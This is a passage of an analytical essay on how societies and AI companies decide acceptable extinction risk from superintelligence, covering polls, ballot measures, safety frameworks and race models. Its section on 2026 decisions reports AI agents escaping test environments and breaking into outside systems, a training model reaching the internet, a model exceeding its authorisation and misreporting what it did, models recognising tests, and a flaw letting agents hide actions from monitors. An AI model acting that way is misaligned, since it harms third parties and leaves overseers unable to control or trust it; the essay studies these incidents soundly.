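Inaction is also risky. HSE noted that people who avoid one danger are usually choosing another, and a country that rejects nuclear power may burn more fossil fuel. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that if every option carries danger, a strong precautionary principle forbids all of them, including doing nothing. Delaying AI would cost lives, and an engineered disease that superintelligence might have stopped could even cause extinction. Delaying and proceeding would then have the same worst outcome, so maximin would give no reason to prefer either.

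Defenders of precaution reply by narrowing the rule. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, would apply maximin only to realistic threats, and only under three conditions. People must lack reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options must have possible outcomes they could not accept. When the rule covers only irreversible ruin, waiting and building no longer count as equally dangerous, because a society can still build the technology after waiting too long but cannot recover from extinction.

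Superintelligence fits the first and third conditions fairly well. The second is harder to meet. Healthy people in rich countries may care little about gains beyond the life they already have, but a dying patient has a great deal to gain, and a long delay is irreversible for them too. The reply therefore works only if "ruin" means the ruin of humanity as a whole. It also supports a pause better than a permanent ban, since giving up the technology for good would also be irreversible.

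### Who would pick the number

Koessler and colleagues think regulators should set risk thresholds, because companies do not bear most of the harm and so have weaker reasons to be careful. HSE wrote that the people who bear a risk should judge whether it is tolerable, and left Parliament and the public to weigh nuclear power's benefits against its dangers. Open University teaching material similarly leaves scientists to measure and explain risks, and society as a whole to decide what to tolerate.

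Regulators have usually set limits on risk in one of three ways. Some look at risks that people already accept, such as driving, though people can choose to stop driving. Most copy other industries, which may be why so many limit an individual's yearly risk to 1 in a million. A few weigh costs against benefits, which for AI would reopen the disputes about long lives and future generations. Shipping regulators borrowed a ratio of benefit to risk from aviation, where benefit was measured by company revenue. Revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

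The British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is a reasonable starting point for extinction risk. It would be odd to allow a greater risk of killing everyone than of killing one person who lives near a chemical plant, unless the benefits were extraordinary and widely shared. People who expect such benefits would have to persuade everyone else to accept a higher limit.

Britain took six years to settle its nuclear limits. A public inquiry called for published guidelines in 1986, HSE issued a first version for comment in 1988, and the revised version followed another inquiry. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the approach to other industries, after a consultation that drew more than 150 responses. The limits applied only in Britain. HSE could not include French reactors in its calculations, although an accident at some of them could have affected southern Britain.

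## What the public prefers

HSE held that the people who bear a risk should judge it. On that view, public opinion on AI matters. In polls from autumn 2026, most Americans said AI was developing too fast and put safety ahead of winning a race. People in Britain and Germany also favour safety, but the preference is weak in China and India. Pollsters have learned much less about how much growth, or how many cures, people would give up to lower existential risk.

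### American polls in autumn 2026

Reuters and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,277 American adults online over four days ending on September 20. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73 percent thought it was more important for the United States to ensure safe and responsible AI development than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, while 23 percent thought the opposite. Fifty-five percent said slowing development would be a good thing, and 13 percent said it would be a bad thing. The rest were unsure or did not answer. The margin of error was 3 percentage points.

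Amodei's call for slower progress that month and Hubinger's warning of extinction may have raised support for a slowdown. About 69 percent of respondents had followed the news that AI companies were asking for a slowdown. But the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society had risen only from 36 percent in August to 39 percent, a change within the margin of error.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they were optimistic about scientific advances. This preference is closer to pacing than to a ban, but someone who wants AI development to continue could still support a ban on superintelligence alone.

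The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled Americans about the speed of AI development in the run-up to the November elections. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64 percent said it was too fast, 27 percent said it was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats thought it was too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. People under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 or over. The age difference fits Bostrom's calculation that older people have more reason to hurry, but younger people may just be more worried about finding work.

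Americans supported restraint before the events of 2026. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative survey from 2023 that asked about slowing AI development and banning advanced systems. It found broad support for regulation, which was higher among people who trusted the government or thought AI risky, and lower among those who trusted AI companies. Trust in AI companies is now low, with 73 percent of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

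### Separating safety from everything else

A poll about a particular law measures support for the law as a whole. Someone who supports the European Union's AI Act may like its emphasis on safety, its reliance on governments or its reach across many countries. A conjoint experiment separates these reasons by showing people proposals with randomly chosen features.

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and chose one proposal from each pair. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". It was written by either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

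People chose about 56 percent of the safety proposals and 44 percent of the innovation proposals, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. Because the computer chose the features at random, safety proposals were as likely as innovation proposals to come from governments or to apply internationally. The effects of those other features cancel out on average, so the gap must come from the proposals' purpose. People preferred governments to firms by only 2.9 points, and international rules to national ones by the same amount.

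The gap understates how often people preferred safety to the alternative, because both proposals had the same purpose in about three pairs out of seven. When the purposes differed, the figures imply that people chose safety about 61 percent of the time, and Americans about 65 percent. The American majority is clear but smaller than in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, where about 76 percent of those who picked a side chose safety. The two surveys offered different alternatives to safety, innovation in one and national advantage in the other.

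Many respondents may not have had firm views. Respondents chose the proposal shown first 55.8 percent of the time, so a proposal's position on the screen affected their choices almost as much as its purpose did. Safety and innovation appeared first equally often, which keeps this tendency from distorting the results. About 39 percent of respondents failed an attention check, and preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

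The preference for safety was similar for workplaces (12.1 points), policing (11.8) and warfare (13.7). Support for international rules was strongest for warfare, at 5 points. Left-right politics made little difference. People cared more about safety if they thought AI risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly. None of the proposals in the experiment concerned extinction or the speed of frontier development, so this general preference for safety might not carry over to either.

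### Differences between countries

The next table gives the effect of each feature in percentage points. A negative number means people preferred the opposite, and an asterisk marks an effect small enough to be due to chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
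| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Chinese respondents were the most likely to see AI as an opportunity, yet they also agreed most strongly that it needs regulation. Their agreement averaged 5.59 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.28 across all seven countries. People can evidently want a lot of regulation without wanting it to put safety ahead of innovation. Asking them only whether AI should be regulated will therefore show little about how fast they want it to develop.

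The Indian and Chinese preferences for safety may be real but small. Both are statistically significant in the unweighted results, but the unweighted Indian sample contains too many educated people. The researchers corrected for this by counting some Indian respondents as heavily as 17 people.

Other European evidence is also mixed. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31 percent were confident that AI would benefit humanity. The paper also cites a European Union survey in which more than 60 percent viewed AI and robots at work positively, while 84 percent said that AI needed careful management.

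These results provide a rough test of Jones's prediction that richer people should be more cautious about AI. Preferences for safety were strongest in the three richest countries in the experiment. But Lundgren and Tallberg found that, within countries, the preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these.

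One possible explanation is that Jones assumed everyone would share in the growth, while well-paid professionals may expect to gain more from AI than other people. The experiment is only weak evidence against his prediction, because he was writing about extinction, which respondents were not asked about. The experiment also included none of the world's poorest countries, where his argument should matter most.

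### How much extinction risk people would accept

Jones and Bostrom both calculate how large a chance of extinction is worth accepting for a given benefit. None of these surveys of the public includes that question. In the closest ones, respondents judge how likely extinction is or how much attention it deserves.

In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 70 percent agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares this with a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, of whom only about 40 percent agreed. Neither survey asked respondents to give anything up, so a person could agree and still want to build superintelligence quickly, with more spending on safety.

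Kestin and Soares also surveyed people at a Harvard event in March 2026 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where Soares argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone and Kestin raised counterarguments. Of the 89 people who completed surveys before and after, half initially put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at about 50 percent or higher if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Afterwards, the median answer was in the range from 60 to 80 percent. People who attend such an event are not typical of the public, so the levels of their estimates are less useful than the change. A third of them raised their estimates after about an hour, including 60 percent of those who had known little about the subject, so public estimates of this risk could also change quickly.

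Even a reliable public estimate of the risk would not show how much risk people accept. A survey to measure that would have to state the probability of catastrophe, the benefit, who would receive it and what would happen without AI. Häggström doubts that many people would gamble on a vastly longer life, and such a survey could test this. Until someone runs a sound one, the best substitute is the value of a statistical life, though it is based on much smaller risks to one person at a time.

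### What moves people to act

Most people express concern about AI's dangers when asked, but they may still rank other problems higher. In the June 2025 survey, people considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

Trippenbach and colleagues then tested which messages would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they showed 1,063 people sets of four messages drawn from a list of 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Jobs scored highest, children second and existential risk last.

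The authors suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience of anything like an AI takeover. Warnings about extinction had moved the authors themselves to act, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. But each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one could drag down the average, as a message about an AI therapist did for the mental health theme. The summary also overstates the results. It says existential risk came last in every group, but it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

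The test measured what motivates people rather than what they believe. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. One respondent, a Minnesota truck driver, said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also mentioned the killer robots in *The Terminator*. Politicians who hear mostly about jobs could wrongly conclude that voters do not care about losing control of AI.

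The evidence that people gave AI a low priority also predates the incidents and warnings of 2026. AI had become more prominent by the November elections. According to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, 56 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so the 56 percent includes people worried only about a data centre near their home.

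### Slower, but ahead of China

Slightly under half of Americans in the AP-NORC poll said that competing with China was extremely or very important, while 64 percent said that AI was developing too fast. These shares add up to more than 100 percent, so the two groups must overlap. Between about a tenth and nearly half of Americans hold both views.

A person can hold both views, as Amodei does. They conflict if slowing down would make the United States lose that lead, and the polls don't measure how many people would then change their minds. The Reuters/Ipsos question comes closest because people had to choose, but it left out the possibility that the safe option would leave China ahead. "Safely and responsibly" is also an easy phrase to support. People might answer differently if the question offered a six-month delay and a smaller lead over China.

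An international agreement could remove some of the conflict, but the conjoint experiment found little enthusiasm for one in the two countries that matter most. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. The experiment did not cover a treaty on superintelligence, so the public might still support one.

### Votes against data centres

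On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 measures, and voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, where voters rejected extra review of large industrial projects.

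Other totals differ because they count different things. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, quotes a tally for the whole of 2026 by the election website Ballotpedia, in which 46 of 47 decided measures favoured limits. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed only five measures in April, so the movement grew quickly. For Ohio, WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* counts communities, while Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) counts 21 restrictions. The city of Wilmington held four separate zoning votes, which would account for the difference. All these totals come from private trackers and news reports, not official returns, but they all show Harwood as the only place where the industry won.

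Many of the measures were narrower than a ban. Some applied only to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts of power, and others lasted only 180 days. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts at least six outright bans among 41 measures, although its headline says that all ten states voted to ban data centres.

The votes are weak evidence of what the public thinks about existential risk because most of the arguments were about electricity, the size of the sites, the loss of farmland and voters' lack of a say. An organiser in northern Florida told Mother Jones (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026) that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres when he knocked on their doors. Angela Huffman, who helped lead the opposition in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, said that she does not oppose AI in general.

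The places that voted were not typical either. Residents had proposed more than half of the measures themselves, and they were most likely to do so where opposition was already strong. Nearly 77 percent of voters in Upper Sandusky supported a ban, and about 80 percent in Wilmington rejected each zoning change. By comparison, 55 percent of Ohio adults in a statewide poll opposed data centres in their communities.

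A local ban also does little to slow AI if the company can build elsewhere, so someone who fears extinction may see no point in moving a data centre to the next county. For the same reason, someone who wants the fastest possible progress can still vote to keep one out of town.

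## How AI companies decide

AI companies choose which models to train and when to release them. Voters can keep a data centre out of their town, but they don't make those choices. Companies usually decide under a safety framework, a written policy that links a model's abilities to safeguards and decisions. Each company writes its own framework and can change it.

### From test to release at OpenAI

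OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold makes an existing danger much worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model at "Critical" creates a new kind of danger, for example by devising and carrying out novel attacks on well-defended computer systems when given only a general goal.

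Before OpenAI releases a model, staff test a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, since refusals would hide what it can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee whose members the company's leaders appoint for one-year terms. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and, if so, whether the safeguards are good enough. As safeguards, OpenAI might train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its users, offer it only to trusted customers or limit the systems it can reach.

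The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board's safety committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI may not release a High model without adequate safeguards. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what they should be.

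OpenAI can lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, objects that it is very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse must provide.

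### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that earlier versions of the policy defined levels of capability and the protections needed at each level to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic had promised to pause if a model reached a level before the protections were ready. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgement.

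Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that promise. The company now relies on a published plan for safety work and on Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and can undergo external review. It separately lists the measures it recommends for the whole industry.

Anthropic said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes its main argument that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Firstpost, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

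The argument is strongest when a pause would not slow anyone else. But any company can make it, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi credits the earlier policy with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks. He objects that the new version replaces firm barriers with arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable. Outsiders can still dispute a Risk Report, but it is harder for them to show that the company has broken a rule.

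Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 8. The limits on the nuclear industry also changed, but British regulators set them after public inquiries, and plant owners could not rewrite them.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

These policies commonly set conditions for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI took some of its criteria for choosing which dangers to track from Meta's framework, and modelled its internal reports partly on Anthropic's.

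AI companies differ in how they define an unacceptable model. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" and designs tests to give a warning before a model reaches one. Meta's 2025 framework started from specific disasters, and Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one of them. The word "uniquely" could allow a model that is no more dangerous than a competitor's. xAI's 2025 framework used numerical pass marks, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden requests in tests. Pass marks are easier to check than judgements about disasters, but they are uninformative if the test is poor.

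### The decisions of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Over the next few months, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped or restricted their own work.

| Decision | Trigger | How long it lasted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training | The Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks, but until August 28 for the largest run | Delayed research and extra computing power for monitoring |
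| OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra | Evidence of Critical cyber abilities | Several weeks of delays, then limited access at launch | Later release and interruptions to legitimate work |
| Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations | Unauthorised access to other organisations during tests | Several weeks | Delayed testing and some training |
| OpenAI paused training again | A model in training reached the internet | 11 days, until October 1 | Delayed training and research |
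| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | Still held back on November 18 | A planned October release |

OpenAI's framework gives the final decision on a release to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. The company's posts about the summer pauses and Astra's release describe them as company decisions and don't say who proposed or opposed them.

**The first pause.** OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let work resume case by case. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" but gave no dollar figure (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It estimated that its new monitoring adds about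 20 percent to the computing power the monitored models use. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said that researchers could not proceed until their work met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

The agents' break-in happened during internal testing, which exposed a weakness in a process built mainly around releases. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which models could use tools.

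OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for more than five weeks after disclosing the break-in. In the AI Futures Project's model, postponing one large run hardly delays dangerous capabilities, but OpenAI also restricted other research, so the actual delay in those capabilities may have been longer.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in GPT-6 Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. The company had expected to update its safety framework before any model reached that point. Eleven days later, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Some Astra training and testing continued under stricter security.

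OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released the model two days later, but at first limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in tests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also put both models in a simulation that tempted them to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of tests, and Astra in none.

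Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how strictly one reads "halt further development". The company slowed work on Astra and strengthened its protections, but did not stop all development while it decided what a Critical model required. It also did not say what refusal rate would have been too low. The model refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, so other safeguards had to catch about one in twelve.

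OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also includes evaluations by outside testers Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in the Institute's own simulations. OpenAI had described Astra as its most aligned model to date. Both findings can be correct because the tests differed, but Astra's good behaviour in OpenAI's simulation did not carry over to every other one.

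Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from August 31, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, but it stopped this work without waiting for competitors. A short halt to repair a known fault is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping development until safety research catches up.

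On September 20, an OpenAI model in training that should have been offline used a configuration error to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring alerted staff after 15 minutes, but they did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later. Under rules OpenAI had announced in August, staff should pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this was such an alert, they took about two hours too long.

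OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to attack its defences. Some of the agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. The company repaired the flaws they used and said it found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while evading its monitors (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*).

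On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, she described a trade-off in which a model that persists when a task gets difficult may also be more likely to exceed its instructions.

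This is good evidence that a company can give up a planned release, but weaker evidence that it will sacrifice profit for safety, because customers also dislike an assistant that acts without permission and misreports its work. A harder test would be whether a company would hold back a model that customers loved and only the safety staff distrusted.

Of the five decisions, only the restrictions on GPT-6 Astra followed from a capability threshold. The other four were responses to something a model had done, in a test or outside one. Companies responded quickly to these incidents and had a chance to repair a fault each time, which they would not have after an existential catastrophe.

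### Changes since October

OpenAI has since added checks before the release stage. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, 2026, described safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before it goes to customers. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

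These changes address the weakness that the Hugging Face break-in exposed, but outsiders have confirmed only part of the work. On October 22, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

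### The cost of falling behind

Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of about $2 trillion. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, but that it made an operating loss of $8 billion and planned to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which thezvi wrote after reading the full filing, puts the company's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, more than three times the total for 2025.

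If a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by 10 percent, delaying it for three months would cost the company about $1.7 billion at its third-quarter sales rate. Customers might also leave for a competitor with a better model. In 2025, nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue came from two customers without long-term contracts.

Anthropic's business plan depends on speed. As thezvi reads the filing, the company intends to use AI to build better AI and believes that it will lose to its competitors if it fails. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also warned investors that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and protect them. The plan depends on reaching fully automated AI research, which OpenAI's framework treats as a Critical ability that would require a halt until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards.

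Investors have some reasons to want caution. A model that breaks into other companies' systems can bring lawsuits and drive customers away. But shareholders would bear only a tiny part of the loss from an existential catastrophe, so share prices are a poor measure of that danger. OpenAI offers some evidence that safety can affect financing. It filed confidentially for a share sale in June, but Altman has since signalled that the sale would not go ahead amid growing safety risks.

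Safety work also competes with other research for computing power. According to the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic said in September that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research during a sample week in July went to safety. That is well below the 25 percent the AI Futures Project gives as an example in its proposal, which counts all of a company's computing power, not just the part used for research.

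### Boards, trusts and foundations

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. This gives directors a legal basis for withholding a profitable release but does not require them to withhold it. Only shareholders can sue if directors fail to balance the two.

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose directors. But the founders hold a special class of shares, and thezvi concludes from the filing that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. The trust would gain control once enough founders had left. Thezvi considers it a good governance body but not one devoted to AI safety. The trust existed when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and did not prevent the change, though its members may have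 agreed with it.

OpenAI's equivalent is a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors. The Foundation's safety committee oversees decisions about frontier models. OpenAI's posts on the August pause and the Astra release do not mention the committee, so they provide no evidence that it changed either decision. The committee could still influence decisions if executives avoid plans they expect it to reject.

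The best-known use of such power came in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him then left the board. The episode showed that a board's legal power has little effect when employees and investors side with the chief executive, although the dispute was not about whether to release a particular model.

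Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and xAI belong to listed companies and have no comparable trust or foundation above them. xAI's owner, SpaceX, sold shares to the public in June.

### Judges of their own work

The companies' best argument for deciding themselves is that they know the most. They can examine a model months before anyone else, understand how they trained it, and can stop a training run within hours. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra the day after forming it, and no legislature could have acted that fast. The venture capitalist David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, also thinks the companies should manage any safety risks themselves.

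Anthropic goes further and argues that making AI safer requires building more powerful AI, as The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reports. OpenAI's use of its own agents to find holes in its defences gives this some support. But the same reasoning could justify almost any advance, and Anthropic accepts that more powerful models may behave more dangerously.

Critics reply that knowing the most does not make a company impartial. At OpenAI, leaders appoint the committee that advises them, and the chief executive, who wants the product to succeed, decides whether it is safe enough. At Anthropic, the company judges whether its own reasons for proceeding are good enough. Under either arrangement, decisions can lean towards release even if everyone acts in good faith, because the evidence is usually uncertain, while what the company would lose by waiting is clear.

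Companies also have limited knowledge of their own models. Anthropic told investors that its models may recognise when it is testing them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Companies may not notice some abilities until after release. Häggström raised the same problem about testing a superintelligence, and it already affects the tests companies use to make decisions.

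Outside evaluators can narrow the gap between what AI companies know and what outsiders know, and Anthropic has agreed to let some evaluators work inside the company. They are less able to change a company's decisions. METR and Redwood published their findings on OpenAI's systems without having verified the repairs, three weeks after OpenAI had resumed training its most advanced models.

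## Competition, and attempts to agree on a slower pace

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it argued that less careful competitors would carry on and set the pace. Those competitors can make the same argument about Anthropic, so companies that would all prefer less risk can still end up taking more of it. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

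### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

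A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, and they consider a competitor's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose first that teams know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains ε × s × e/µ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The teams reach an equilibrium, where none can gain by changing its own safety level, when the gain equals the cost:

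s = µ/(e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams take every precaution. Otherwise they take too few. They would all be better off if every team chose complete safety, because each would have the same chance of winning as before and no disaster could happen. But any one team could then gain by taking fewer precautions.

The next table uses the model's formulas with µ = 2, which means the largest possible difference in capability matters twice as much as giving up all precautions. The first two columns of results are for the highest enmity, e = 1.

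| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams | Five teams, half the enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

More competitors raise the chance of disaster because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. But when teams don't know their rivals' capability, and skill affects who wins much more than risk-taking does, extra teams can make the race slightly safer. This is because only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

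Information raises the danger because it lets teams see when a race is close. If e is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, the leader cuts its safety to 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster, because otherwise the runner-up could win by dropping all its precautions. Teams that didn't know how close they were would have no reason to react this way.

The high figures depend on strong enmity between the teams, which the model calls e. Most people would much rather see a competitor succeed than die, so e should be small for an existential catastrophe. If e is 0.1, five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability take every precaution, and even when they know everyone's capability, the chance of disaster is only 12 percent. The model therefore best describes people who doubt the danger, or who think a competitor's victory would itself be a disaster, as some American and Chinese officials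 may.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. In the clearest case, a competitor is sure to launch an equally dangerous system, so a company faces the same catastrophe whether or not it launches. Only the prize for coming first then affects its decision. This reasoning fails if holding back makes the competitor more likely to hold back too.

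### When companies can respond to each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that keep developing AI until each decides to stop for good. Further development raises a firm's profits but may cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If another month of work would raise a firm's future profits by 3 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, the firm continues even if its competitor has stopped. If the risk is 4 percent, the firm prefers to stop as long as its competitor stops too.

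Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so an agreement needs penalties. Hassabis and Amodei instead described a situation in which each would stop if the others did. In that case, companies mainly need assurance that the others have stopped.

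With perfect information, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model get that assurance. Each knows that the other will see it stop and then want to stop as well, so neither goes beyond the point where the risk outweighs the extra profit. If each firm is too slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes. They will certainly do so if each thinks it too likely that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. Faster detection can do harm when trust is moderate, because it tempts each firm to wait until it sees the other stop.

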